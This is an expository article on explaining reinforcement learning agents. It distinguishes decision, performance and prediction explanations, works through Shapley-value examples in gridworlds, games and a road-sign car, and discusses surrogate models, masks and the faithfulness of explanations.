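# Explaining reinforcement learning agents: true reasons, faithful explanations and performance

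## Reinforcement learning agents and what it means to explain one

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program called an agent learns what to do by acting and collecting rewards. Explainable reinforcement learning is a younger field that tries to tell people why these agents act as they do. Many of the strongest agents run on neural networks, which nobody can understand just by reading their millions of numbers, so interest in explaining agents has grown. *Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL)* (Bekkemoen, 2023) reviewed 189 studies, most of them from the preceding five years.

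Suppose a delivery robot in an office building reaches a junction in a corridor and turns left. Someone watching could ask why it turned left, whether turning left was a good idea, or what makes the robot deliver quickly on some days and slowly on others. When a trained network controls the robot, the answers to these questions can have very little to do with each other. The questions are easy to confuse because the answers tend to coincide for a competent human courier, who turns left because left is quicker and is quick because she makes turns like that one.

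### States, rewards and values

At each time step the robot is in some state $s$, which covers where it stands, what it carries and which doors are open. It takes an action $a$, such as moving left, moving right or stopping. The environment, which is everything outside the agent, then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward $r$. The designers choose what earns reward. Suppose they give this robot 10 points for delivering a parcel and nothing for anything else.

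A real robot never receives the whole state, only observations such as camera images. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the general agent as keeping an internal state that it updates with each new observation. Most of the standard formulas instead treat the observation as the full state and assume that what happens next depends only on the present state and action. Researchers call a problem that meets these assumptions a Markov decision process.

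The agent's policy, written $\pi$, is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. Some policies always give the same action in the same state. Others give each action a probability, say 0.7 for left and 0.3 for right, and the agent draws from them. When such an agent goes left, part of the reason is chance, and the rest of the explanation is why the policy gave left a probability of 0.7.

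Because one turn can pay off many steps later, the agent learns to maximise the return and not the next reward. The return from time $t$ is

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k}$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Bekkemoen gives several reasons for discounting. Later rewards are less certain, humans and animals prefer theirs early, and with $\gamma$ below 1 the infinite sum stays finite. The expected return of a policy, averaged over starting points and chance, is its performance.

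The quantity that matters most for judging a single action is the action value:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,G_t \;\big|\; \text{take } a \text{ in } s \text{, then follow } \pi\,\big]$$

This is the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows its policy from then on. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9. If turning left gets the parcel delivered on the third step, the return is $0.9^2 \times 10 = 8.1$. If turning right takes five steps, the return is $0.9^4 \times 10$, or about 6.6. Now suppose a fire door blocks the left corridor half of the time, and the agent can't tell from the junction whether it is shut. When it is shut, the detour makes the trip nine steps long, and the return is about 4.3. The value of turning left falls to the average of 8.1 and 4.3, which is 6.2. Turning left is now a suboptimal action, meaning that its true value is lower than that of another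 action available in the same state.

Turning left is the worse choice even on a day when the door happens to be open and the robot arrives early, because the value of turning left is an average over what might happen. The robot contains only an estimate of that value, which can differ from the true value. For example, a robot that learned its route before anyone installed the fire door may still have an estimate of 8.1 for left.

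An optimal policy has the highest expected return of any policy, and $Q^*$ denotes its action values. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) points out that anyone who has $Q^*$ can obtain an optimal policy by taking the action with the largest value in each state. It also defines the advantage of an action as $A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$, where $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the expected return from the state when the agent follows its policy. If our robot goes left with probability 0.7, the advantage of left is about −0.1, which means that going left is slightly worse for this robot than following its policy as usual.

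The superscript in $Q^{\pi}$ shows that the value depends on what this particular agent will do later. If the robot always gets stuck in a doorway along the right-hand corridor, then going right is a bad choice for this robot, though a better robot should do it. So whether left was a good choice can depend on whether we assume the robot then follows its own policy or the best possible one.

### How the agent picks an action

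Agents differ in what happens between the camera and the wheels, and an explanation has to respect the difference.

A value-based agent estimates an action value for each available action and, apart from occasional experiments during training, takes the action with the largest estimate. The deep Q-network, which uses a neural network to produce those estimates, is the standard example. Such an agent compares left and right before the robot turns, and an investigator can print the two estimates to see which was larger.

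A policy-based agent chooses actions without comparing their estimated values. Training adjusts the policy itself, step by step, to raise the return. *Opinion-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that such methods explore more thoroughly than value-based ones but can learn unstably. Actor-critic methods are the usual compromise. They train an actor network, which is the policy, alongside a critic network, which estimates values and uses them to evaluate the actor's choices. *Deep Dive into Model-free Reinforcement Learning for Biological and Robotic Systems* (2024) explains that without a critic, the update for an action depends on the return from a single run, which may have been lucky or unlucky. The critic replaces that return with an estimate of the expected return over all possible futures.

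Once training ends, the critic in an ordinary agent of this kind has no further job. The actor alone turns the camera image into an action. An engineer could delete the critic and the robot would turn left exactly as before. The critic may well rate left above right, and its ratings did shape the actor during training, but they are not part of the computation that produced this turn. (Many designs let the two networks share their early layers, which blurs the picture somewhat.)

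Something similar holds for reward, which training uses to change the network's weights. The policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, is a function of the state and does not take the reward $r$ as an input. A parcel-delivery robot with frozen weights usually receives no reward signal and works just as well without one. The exceptions include agents that keep learning while in use and agents that plan ahead with a model that predicts future rewards. In Murphy's general diagram, the agent even computes its own rewards by comparing its internal state with a goal, though these go into a store from which the agent learns.

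### Scores, maps and stand-ins

Saulières (2025), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, sorts more than 250 papers by whether they try to explain the whole policy, a particular sequence of interactions, or a single action in a single state. "Why did it turn left?" is a question about a single action, and the most common kind of answer is a feature attribution, a list of scores for how much each part of the input contributed to some chosen output of the network. There are many ways to compute these scores, and one popular family uses Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a total among the players who produced it.

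When the input is an image, researchers usually overlay the scores on it as a heat map, called a saliency map. Saulières's example is the work of Greydanus and colleagues on agents that play Atari video games. To make their perturbation-based maps, they disturb one small patch of the screen, run the network again, record how much its output changes, and repeat this for every patch. Patches where the disturbance changed the output a lot appear bright.

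The map depends on which output the investigator chooses. An actor-critic agent has at least two, the actor's probability of turning left and the critic's estimate of the return, and their maps may look quite different. A low battery light, for example, could greatly affect the estimate of how well the trip will go without affecting which way the robot turns.

Another approach is to train a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the agent and that people read in its place. Often it is a decision tree, a flowchart of yes-or-no tests on the input with an action at the end of each branch. To build one, researchers run the agent, collect pairs of states and actions, and fit the tree to them. Bekkemoen describes the usual measure of success as accuracy, the share of states in which the surrogate gives the same action as the agent. A surrogate can also be local. *Surrogate Fitness Metrics for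 Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites the example of LIME, which fits a simple model only in the neighbourhood of one input. Other surrogates approximate the agent's action values instead of its actions. Saulières describes linear model U-trees, which do this for a deep Q-network so that a reader can trace which rule led to which estimate.

A stand-in can be much smaller than the network it imitates. One tree in Saulières's survey needed only 1.1% as many parameters. A study on a Mario game used soft decision trees, in which each branching point weighs the whole image and can display its weights as a heat map. Deeper trees played more like the original agent but were harder to read. When a tree has thousands of branches, a person can read any one of them but will struggle to understand the tree as a whole.

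### Readable models and explanations made afterwards

*TREX* (2026) gives the standard version of the field's basic division, which is between intrinsic and post-hoc methods. Intrinsic methods restrict the agent to structures that people can follow, such as decision trees or short programs. Post-hoc methods keep a complex network as the agent and apply a separate technique, such as saliency maps, to explain it after training.

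A decision tree can be a robot's policy or a post-hoc explanation of it, depending on whether the tree controls the robot. VIPER, an algorithm by Bastani and colleagues, trains a tree to imitate a deep network. Saulières reports that the tree performs as well as the network and allows formal checks, for instance that the policy never loses at the Atari game Pong. If engineers install the tree in the robot, reading it shows what the robot does. If they leave the network in control, a proof about the tree applies to the robot only if the network agrees with the tree in every state that matters.

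*The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) describes a trade-off between two ways of explaining a system. With a readable model, a user can in theory see exactly what the model is doing, but it may not perform as well as a deep network. A separate explanatory model, or surrogate, works with whatever system performs best, but it necessarily differs from the way that system operates, which makes it hard for a user to trust that nothing important has been left out. The paper proposes making explanations interactive, so that users can keep digging until they are satisfied. This helps less when an explanation is wrong than when it is too short, because digging further into a bad surrogate only reveals more of the surrogate. A user's satisfaction therefore doesn't show that an explanation is faithful, meaning that it correctly represents what produced the action.

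Bekkemoen observes that researchers often use "interpretability" and "explainability" interchangeably and that no single definition has been agreed on. He calls interpretability passive, a property a system has, and explainability active, something a system does. Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, an influential survey of social science research on explanation, treats the two words as equivalent, while *Bridging the Transparency Gap* (2023) firmly distinguishes between them. Because usage varies, readers can't infer much from an author's choice of word.

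### Explaining a decision and justifying it

A reason can be true of a robot's surroundings without being the reason the robot acted. Suppose someone asks the robot's engineer why it turned left, and she replies that left is the shorter way to room 12. She is right about the building, but the robot may have turned left for another reason. Perhaps the shorter corridors in the training building all had blue tape along the floor, and the network learned to turn towards blue tape. In that case, if someone moved the tape to the other corridor, the robot would take the longer route.

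Miller would say that the engineer has justified the turn without explaining it. He defines a justification as an account of why a decision is good, whether or not it describes the process that led to the decision. He takes the distinction from Biran and Cotton's *Explanation and justification in machine learning* (2017). *Bridging the Transparency Gap* calls justification teleological, meaning that it appeals to the end a decision serves and not to the mechanism behind it. A decision can also be explained without being justified, as in "The network turns towards blue tape", which explains the turn but gives no reason to think it was a good one.

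More recently, Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026) made nearly the same distinction: explanations describe how a decision came about, and justifications give reasons meant to make it acceptable. Their standard for a justification differs slightly from Miller's because it depends on whether the people affected can accept the decision, which they may be unable to do even if it is good by every measure.

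Drawing on work in philosophy and psychology, Miller argues that why-questions are contrastive. People ask why one thing happened rather than another, even when they leave the other thing unsaid. "It has a parcel for room 12" explains why the robot moved rather than stayed put, but if both corridors lead to room 12, it doesn't explain why the robot went left rather than right. The choice of contrast also affects measurements of a network. If the presence of a parcel raises the network's scores for left and right equally, an attribution for the left score alone will mark the parcel as important, while an attribution for the difference between the two scores will give it zero.

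## Explaining a decision and explaining performance

Attribution scores also depend on whether they measure contributions to the robot's choice or to its success. Suppose both corridors are equally long, and the delivery robot turns left because of an arrow on the wall. The arrow fully accounts for the turn but makes no difference to the delivery time. Someone who asks why the robot turned left needs to hear about the arrow. A building manager who asks which signs the robot needs should learn that removing this one wouldn't slow the delivery.

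Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, argued that researchers had overlooked the manager's question. Several groups had taken SHAP, a popular software package for computing Shapley values, and run it on an agent's policy or its value estimates. They had not worked out what the resulting scores meant for an agent that acts over many steps, and none of the scores measured what a feature does for performance. (A feature is one of the numbers that describe the state, such as the robot's position along the corridor.)

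*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) extends the argument and separates behaviour, outcomes and predictions. Behaviour is the agent's choice of action, so an explanation of behaviour is a decision explanation. Outcomes are the measurable results of what the agent does. The paper concentrates on expected return, so its explanation of outcomes is a performance explanation. Predictions are estimates of those results, made by the agent or an onlooker.

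Predictions need separate treatment because a feature can help forecast the return without affecting it. If the corridors are crowded at five o'clock, an onlooker can use a clock on the wall to predict a slow delivery, even if the robot doesn't use the clock.

### Sharing out the credit

When a group of players produces a total together, the Shapley value of player $i$ is

$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{C \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(|F|-|C|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\big]$$

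Here $F$ is the set of all players, $C$ is any group that leaves out player $i$, and $v(C)$ is what that group achieves on its own. The term in square brackets is the amount player $i$ adds by joining $C$. If the players arrive one at a time in random order, the fraction is the probability that player $i$ arrives to find exactly the group $C$ already there. So a player's Shapley value is the amount the player adds on arrival, averaged over every possible order.

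Beechey and colleagues give the example of a 100-seat parliament in which two parties hold 49 seats each and a third holds 2. No party has a majority alone, but any two together do. If the parties join a coalition one at a time, the second to join always turns a losing group into a winning one. Each party is second in a third of the possible orders, so all three get a value of 1/3, including the party with 2 seats.

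Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that no other rule meets four conditions of fairness:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the difference between what everyone achieves and what nobody achieves.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every group get the same share.
- Nullity: a player who adds nothing to any group gets nothing.
- Linearity: in a weighted sum of two games, each player's share is the same weighted sum of the player's shares in the two games.

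To explain an agent, Beechey and colleagues treat the features of the current state as the players. The formula stays the same, and only $v(C)$ changes.

For behaviour, $v(C)$ is $\tilde{\pi}_s^a(C)$, the probability that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ when it observes only the features in $C$. The shares add up to the difference between the probability when it observes every feature and the probability when it observes none.

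For outcomes, $v(C)$ is an expected return:

$$\tilde{v}_s^{\pi}(C) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu}[\,G_t \mid s_t = s\,]$$

The policy $\mu$ chooses actions using only the features in $C$ in state $s$, and follows the original policy $\pi$ in every other state. A feature receives credit here only if hiding it changes what the agent does and that change affects the return.

For predictions, the agent sees everything and acts as usual, and only the forecaster is short of information:

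$$\hat{v}_s^{\pi}(C) = \mathbb{E}[\,\hat{V}^{\pi}(S) \mid S_C = s_C\,]$$

This is the average of the value estimates $\hat{V}^{\pi}$ over all the states that match the known features, weighted by how often the agent visits them.

### A car that follows road signs

The 2025 paper works through an example small enough to calculate by hand. A self-driving car crosses a city, and a sign at each junction shows the direction and distance to the car's destination. The first sign points right and gives 10 miles, so the car turns right. Turning left would have led to the destination by an equally short route. The second sign points left and gives 2 miles. The car turns left and arrives. A wrong turn there would have taken it off the map and ended the trip.

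To explain the first turn, we need to know what the car would do if it could read only part of the sign. Beechey and colleagues imagine two cars. Agent A follows the arrow if the arrow is visible and otherwise picks a side at random. Agent B turns right if it sees either the right arrow or the 10 miles, and picks a side at random if it sees neither.

For agent A, seeing the arrow raises the probability of turning right from 0.5 to 1, whether or not the agent has already seen the distance, so the arrow's Shapley value is 0.5. The distance never changes the probability, so its Shapley value is 0. For agent B, whichever feature is seen first adds 0.5 and the second adds nothing, so each feature's Shapley value is the average, 0.25.

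Agents A and B both turn right when they can read the whole sign. Nobody watching them drive could tell them apart, but the correct explanations of their turns differ because they depend on what each car would have done if it could read only half the sign.

Performance is measured by the car's return, without discounting. The car loses 1 point for each turn and earns 10 for reaching the destination. From the first junction it makes two turns whichever way it goes, so its return is always 8. Covering up the sign changes which way the car turns but not how far it travels or its return, so in an explanation of performance both features get 0 for both agents.

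The second junction is different because a wrong turn there lowers the return from 9 to −1. Picking at random therefore gives 4 on average. For agent A, the arrow gets credit for all 5 points of the difference between 9 and 4. For agent B, which can also use the distance, each feature gets 2.5.

A forecaster who can't see the sign knows only that the car is at one of two junctions, where it will earn either 8 or 9, and so predicts 8.5. Reading either "right" or "10 miles" reveals that the car is at the first junction and lowers the prediction to 8. The two features share that drop equally.

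| What the scores divide up | Direction | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| First junction: probability of turning right, agent A | 0.5 | 0 |
| First junction: probability of turning right, agent B | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| First junction: expected return, either agent | 0 | 0 |
| First junction: value estimate | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Second junction: expected return, agent A | 5 | 0 |
| Second junction: expected return, agent B | 2.5 | 2.5 |
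| Second junction: value estimate | 0.25 | 0.25 |

At the first junction, then, the arrow's score is positive for the choice, zero for performance and negative for the prediction. A heat map labelled "importance" could show any of these scores.

### Small worlds where the answers differ

In their 2023 experiments, Beechey and colleagues used games and grids small enough to compute every Shapley value exactly. Gridworld-A has two columns and three rows. The agent starts in the bottom row, loses 1 point per move and gains 10 for reaching the top row. Its features are its coordinates, $x$ and $y$. The best move is always north. An agent without access to either coordinate would still go north and get the same return, so neither coordinate should receive credit for the action or for performance.

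Applying Shapley values to the value of going north nevertheless gives $y$ a score of −0.5 in the bottom-left square. Going north is worth 8 from the bottom row and 9 from the middle row, so a forecaster who doesn't know the agent's position predicts 8.5. Learning that the agent is in the bottom row lowers the prediction to 8, whether or not the forecaster already knows $x$. The score correctly explains the prediction, because the bottom row is further from the goal, but it doesn't explain why the agent went north or how well it did. Studies of traffic signals and of emergency control in power grids had applied SHAP to value functions, and anyone who read their scores as explanations of behaviour would have been mistaken.

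A value-based agent chooses an action by comparing its value estimates, so explaining the choice means explaining the difference between them. In Gridworld-A, going north is worth exactly 1 point more than going east in every square, so an attribution for that difference assigns zero to $y$.

Tic-Tac-Toe produces the opposite error. The agent and its opponent both play perfectly, so every game is a draw and the expected return is always zero. In the position that Beechey and colleagues examine, the opponent has two marks in a line and the agent must block. Attribution on the value function gives zero to all nine squares, because the expected return never changes. Attribution for performance gives the most credit to the opponent's two marks, because an agent that couldn't see them might fail to block and lose.

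In the 2025 paper, Beechey and colleagues add a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, with a two-letter code made from A and B. The agent guesses AA and learns that one letter is right, which leaves AB and BA. This clue helps the agent choose its next guess, so it gets a positive score for that guess and for the agent's performance. It gets a negative score for the predicted return because a clue of zero would have been better, as the agent would have known at once that the code was BB.

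The 2023 paper claims that Shapley values applied to a value function have no relation to behaviour or performance. An example in the later paper makes this claim look too strong. In a game where the agent tries to get a high total from two dice, a die gets a negative prediction score exactly when the best policy re-rolls it. Prediction scores can therefore match behaviour, but a reader can't assume they do without checking the policy.

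#### When knowing more does harm

Gridworld-B shows that a feature can make an agent perform worse. The agent should go east from square 1 and north from every other square it visits. Squares 1 and 2 are side by side in the bottom row. An agent in square 2 that knows only its $y$ coordinate can't rule out being in square 1, so it becomes more likely to go east, which is a mistake. Therefore $y$ contributes negatively to performance in square 2.

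The 2025 paper gives figures for a five-square grid of this kind. In square 2, an agent that observes neither coordinate goes north with probability 6/7 and has an expected return of 6.83. If it observes only $y$, the probability falls to 2/3 and the expected return to 6.5. If it observes $x$, it always goes north and its return is 7. The formula then gives $x$ a score of about 0.33 and $y$ about −0.17. In square 1, the scores are 4 for $x$ and 2 for $y$, because observing either coordinate alone makes the agent more likely to go the right way.

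These are local scores, computed by hiding features in one square and leaving the agent fully informed elsewhere. Beechey and colleagues also compute global scores by hiding features in every square and averaging the results over the squares that the agent visits. In Gridworld-B the global scores are 1.43 for $x$ and 0.64 for $y$, so knowing $y$ helps overall, although it does harm in square 2. An engineer deciding which sensors to pay for would want the global scores, but they would be a poor guide to what happened in a particular square.

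Behaviour scores cannot be summarised in the same way. Beechey and colleagues prove that a feature's contributions to the probability of a given action always average to zero over the states the agent visits, because the scores measure departures from the agent's average behaviour and these departures cancel out.

Gridworld-C is another case where contributions to a choice differ from contributions to performance. In square 5 the best move is north, and $x$ contributes more than $y$ to the probability of making it. But the two contribute equally to performance, because knowing $x$ alone also raises the probability of going east, the worst move available. In square 2, $x$ and $y$ contribute equally to the choice of north, but $y$ contributes more to performance, because knowing $x$ alone makes the agent more likely to go west, the worst move there. A score for one action doesn't measure how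 often the agent takes each of the other actions or how much worse they are.

#### Finding reasons for the numbers

The largest domain in these experiments is Minesweeper on a 4 × 4 board with two hidden mines, which has about 175,000 states. The authors analyse two successive positions, and the same square gets by far the most credit for performance in both. The agent opens this square in the first position, and the number underneath is the only clue that fixes the location of the second mine. The negative performance scores of the unopened squares that hide the mines in the second position are more puzzling. The authors guessed that seeing a square unopened makes the agent more likely to open it. They then computed the scores for behaviour, which explain the agent's decisions rather than its performance. These scores were positive, which supported the guess.

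Beechey and colleagues made a mistake in their analysis of Taxi, a game in which the agent drives to a passenger, picks them up and delivers them, with a penalty of 10 for trying to pick up or drop off in the wrong place. In 2023, they reported that the taxi's $y$ coordinate contributed more to performance than its $x$ coordinate. They explained that an agent given $x$ but not $y$ may try to pick up the passenger in the wrong place and incur the penalty. In 2025, they disclosed that they had accidentally swapped the two coordinates. They maintain that their reasoning was not entirely wrong, but say that it considered only some of the combinations of features that a Shapley value averages over.

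They deserve credit for publishing the correction. But three people who had designed the method and knew the game well still found a convincing reason for a result that was the wrong way round. Other users are unlikely to be more careful.

### What the agent would do with a feature hidden

Every score so far depends on an assumption about how the agent would act without some of its features. A policy gives actions only for complete states, so someone has to supply this assumption.

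Beechey and colleagues consider training a new agent for each set of features, but the new agent would be solving a different problem and might behave nothing like the original, especially if the original performed poorly. They also consider feeding the network a special value that means "unknown", but if that value never appeared in training, the network hasn't learned to treat it as missing information.

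Their own solution is to average over the agent's experience:

$$\tilde{\pi}_s^a(C) = \sum_{s'} p^{\pi}(s' \mid s_C)\,\pi(s', a)$$

The conditional version of the policy averages the probability of action $a$ over all states $s'$ that match the known features, weighting each state by how often the agent is in it. It is provably closer to the original policy, in mean squared error, than any other policy limited to the same features. It requires no retraining and works equally well for good and bad policies.

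But the conditional version can also give credit to a feature that the policy never uses. The standard example is the function $f(X_1, X_2) = X_1$, which ignores $X_2$. Suppose that $X_1$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and that $X_2$ always equals $X_1$. The expected output is 0.5 when neither value is known. If we learn that $X_2$ is 1, we know that $X_1$ is also 1, so the expected output rises to 1, just as it would if we had learned $X_1$ directly. The conditional version therefore splits the increase of 0.5 equally and gives each feature 0.25.

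The same thing happens in the road-sign example. Beechey and colleagues say that the car follows the arrows and doesn't use the distances, but when they apply the conditional version, direction and distance each get 0.25. On this route, 10 miles always goes with a right turn and 2 miles with a left turn, so either half of the sign is enough to predict what the car will do.

The main alternative, the marginal version, fills in a missing feature with values drawn from all of the agent's experience, regardless of the known features. If only the distance, 10 miles, is known, half of the draws produce the sign "left, 10 miles". A car that follows arrows turns left at that sign, so knowing the distance leaves the probability of a right turn at 0.5. Direction then gets 0.5 and distance gets 0, as they should for agent A. Beechey and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers have argued, for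 this reason, that the marginal version may be better.

They prefer the conditional version anyway, arguing that neural networks tend to use every input to some degree, so a truly unused feature is rare outside contrived examples. They also object that the marginal version evaluates the policy in states that can't occur, where the policy's outputs have no clear meaning. They add that their framework works with either version and that users must understand which one they have chosen.

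The argument about neural networks is weaker than it looks, because the conditional version doesn't assign credit in proportion to use. If a network took 99% of its output from $X_1$ and 1% from $X_2$, and the two always matched, each would still get half of the credit.

The objection about impossible states is stronger, but it doesn't apply to the road signs. A Tic-Tac-Toe board with seven noughts can't occur in the game, so an agent's response to it reveals little about how the agent plays. A sign that says "left, 10 miles" is possible, even though this route doesn't have one. Somebody could put one up at the junction and see which way the car turns. This intervention would show whether the car follows the arrow or the number.

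Conditional scores measure how much each feature helps predict what the agent will do. Marginal scores come closer to measuring what the policy responds to, but they risk testing it on combinations of features that make no sense. Conditional scores also depend on the agent's surroundings. If the same car moved to a city where signs at every distance pointed left as often as right, the conditional score for distance would drop from 0.25 to 0, even though the car itself hadn't changed.

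This is a serious limitation for anyone who wants a faithful explanation. The robot described earlier turned towards blue tape because the shorter corridors in its training building all had tape. If its features had included both tape and corridor length, the conditional scores would have split the credit between them, and the engineer would not have learned that the robot was following the tape rather than corridor length. Beechey and colleagues themselves warn that Shapley values do not reveal causal mechanisms or the agent's internal reasoning. They also point to a variant that credits a cause rather than its consequences, but someone has to know the causes first.

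At the first junction, the sign contributes nothing to the return whichever assumption we choose, because no turn there could change the return. At the second junction, the arrow contributes 5 points or 2.5, depending on the assumption.

Larger problems also require more computation. An agent with 36 features has about 69 billion subsets of features to consider. In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Beechey and Şimşek (2025) trained one network to estimate what the agent would do with features hidden and another to predict the Shapley values from those estimates. On a version of Mastermind with 8 features and 53 states, where they could compute the exact answers, the mean squared error fell below 0.01. They then trained the networks to explain behaviour in a version with 36 features and at least 280 billion states. Training stabilised reliably, after about 1.2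 million updates for the estimates and 0.7 million for the Shapley values.

Nobody can compute the exact values for a game of that size, so nobody knows how accurate the predicted ones are. Beechey and Şimşek explain that a low training error for the Shapley network shows only that it agrees with the other network's estimates. They present one board where the scores look sensible, crediting the informative guesses and not the empty rows, but they caution against reading too much into it, and the Taxi example is another reason not to take much reassurance from sensible-looking scores. The approximation also keeps the conditional assumption, so better computation would not remove the problem with unused features.

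### Can one mask explain both?

In *Self-Supervised Discovering of Interpretable Features for Reinforcement Learning*, Shi, Huang and colleagues (2020) claim to show both how an agent makes its decisions and why it performs well or badly. To them, explaining decisions means accurately representing the agent's "intrinsic reasons", which they consider possible even when the action is bad. Explaining performance means finding what makes the agent succeed or fail, especially in places it has never seen.

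Their tool is a mask, an image that is bright where the agent needs to look and dark elsewhere. They first train an agent and freeze it. Then they collect 50,000 pairs of states and actions from it and train a second network to produce a mask $m$ for each image $s$ by minimising

$$L = \sum_i \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \pi(m_i \odot s_i) - \pi(s_i) \rVert^2 + \alpha \lVert m_i \rVert_1$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying the image by the mask, pixel by pixel. The first term penalises the mask if the agent acts differently on the masked image, and the second penalises it for leaving too much of the image visible. The number $\alpha$ sets the balance between them.

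The return doesn't appear in this formula. A mask trained this way picks out a small part of the image that is enough to reproduce the action, which makes it a decision explanation. It isn't unique, because raising $\alpha$ shrinks the bright area. In the Duckietown driving simulator, the masks narrowed to the inner sides of the lane markings as $\alpha$ rose.

Masking also relies on an assumption about hidden features, since it represents a hidden pixel as black. In the Atari game Tennis, something the agent needs to see is already black, so masking it would have changed nothing. Shi and colleagues therefore had to add a small value to every pixel before masking.

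Their results on return are hard to reconcile with the claim about decisions. They tested the driving agent on ten maps with and without the mask, and its return was higher with the mask on nine of them. They conclude that the masks keep relevant information and remove the rest. But if hiding the scenery improves the driving, the scenery must have been affecting it, so the mask leaves out part of what produced the original agent's actions. A completely faithful mask would have preserved the agent's mistakes too.

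To explain performance, Shi and colleagues have to use information from outside the agent. They mark by hand the "true" features of the road, the right edge line and the dashed centre line, partly because the agent earns reward for staying in the middle of the lane and partly because human drivers use these lines. They then measure how much of these features each mask keeps and how much of the background it removes. The product of the two measures correlates with the average return, with an $R^2$ (the share of variation that two quantities have in common) of between 0.50 and 0.76 on four maps. Each measure alone correlates less strongly with return, and the $R^2$ for background removal is never above 0.09.

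These correlations show that this agent drives better through a mask that keeps the lane markings and hides the scenery. They don't explain why the original agent drives well or badly. All the masks belong to the same agent and differ only because the authors varied $\alpha$, and the returns are those of the agent driving with each mask in place.

A comparison of three training algorithms comes closer to explaining performance. Agents trained with PPO did better than those trained with SAC or TD3, and the PPO agents' masks contained less background. Attention to the background may well explain why the other agents did worse. However, three algorithms are a very small sample, the returns again come from masked agents, and agents trained in different ways differ in much more than where they look.

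The masks are most informative about a failure. On two of the unfamiliar maps, the agent has to turn left at a corner surrounded by grass and a lake, which it never encountered in training. As it approaches, the bright area of the mask drifts from the white edge line to the grass and water, and the agent gets stuck. This shift is good evidence about what the agent was responding to, and it suggests an explanation for the failure. Testing that explanation would require removing the grass and the lake without changing the road, then checking whether the agent gets round the corner.

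## What makes an explanation faithful, and how this is tested

The explanation that the grass and the lake led the driving agent astray is easy to believe, but it could still be wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion piece about language-processing systems, argue that researchers often confuse whether an explanation is convincing with whether it is correct. They call an explanation plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately represents the process that led to the system's output.

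A text generator trained on explanations that people wrote for a set of decisions will produce explanations that sound human, but nothing in the training ties them to what the decision-making network computed. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation that the judge takes to be how the system reasoned. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible case here, because it has legal consequences.

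An explanation can help people without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a heat map that highlights random meaningful words whenever the system is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the system when the map highlighted words, and they would make better decisions, even though the maps had nothing to do with how the system worked.

They therefore want to exclude human judgement from tests of faithfulness. Anyone who could recognise a correct account of a network would already understand the network and wouldn't need the explanation. They also want to exclude the correct answers to the task, because a method should explain wrong outputs as well as right ones. An evaluator who assumed the delivery robot was choosing the shorter corridor would mark down a map that showed it following blue tape.

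Simplicity is a separate property. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) trained decision trees and two kinds of regression model to imitate agents that play the Atari games Ms. Pac-Man and RoadRunner and the landing game LunarLander. They cut the trees to three levels for printing but measured the full trees, so the scores are for trees that the reader doesn't see. The Ms. Pac-Man trees also branch on features such as F13, one of 16 numbers that a neural network extracts from the screen. "F13 is above 0.81" is a short condition, but the tree doesn't explain how the network computes F13, and most of the recognition of ghosts and pellets happens in that network.

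Qian and colleagues also had a language model put some of the surrogates' decisions into words. According to one of these explanations, the agent identifies a certain state as a high-certainty case for its action. The explanation reads well, but it attributes to the agent a certainty that is a property of the surrogate tree. The agent took the same action in 99.7% of the 76,141 recorded states that reach this branch of the tree. This percentage doesn't measure how strongly the agent's policy favoured that action in any one of those states.

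Jacovi and Goldberg don't expect any explanation to be perfectly faithful. An explanation is an approximation that loses information, so it will be wrong for some input. Researchers who look for a counterexample nearly always find one, so finding one reveals little about whether the method is good enough to use. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest measuring degrees of faithfulness instead, either for particular systems and tasks or for particular regions of the input. For example, a surrogate for the delivery robot might be reliable in corridors but not near lifts. Jacovi and Goldberg leave other researchers to work out how to measure these degrees.

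### Agreement with the agent's actions

The usual measure of a surrogate is the share of states in which it picks the same action as the agent. For a surrogate $\hat{\pi}$ and an agent's policy $\pi$, this action agreement over a set of states $S$ is

$$F(\hat{\pi}, \pi) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \mathbb{1}\{\hat{\pi}(s) = \pi(s)\}$$

The term in the sum is 1 when the two actions match and 0 when they differ. Many authors simply call this number fidelity.

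*Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian and Zhao, 2026) measures how often a surrogate agrees with the agent it explains. The paper extends SILVER, an earlier method that builds a surrogate out of Shapley values. The new version looks for a state on the border between each pair of actions, records the agent's action there, and fits a surrogate to the results. Ms. Pac-Man has nine actions, which make 36 pairs, so the surrogate is fitted to only 36 states. A logistic regression agreed with one Ms. Pac-Man agent in 82.9% of states but played badly, while a tree that agreed with a RoadRunner agent in only 54.7% of states scored higher than that agent.

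ReShap uses all the states from 1,000 episodes of play instead of a few border cases, but the mismatch between agreement and return remains. On LunarLander, a tree that agreed with a deep Q-network in 78.0% of states earned 45.6% of the network's return, while a logistic regression that agreed in 73.0% of states earned 198.4%.

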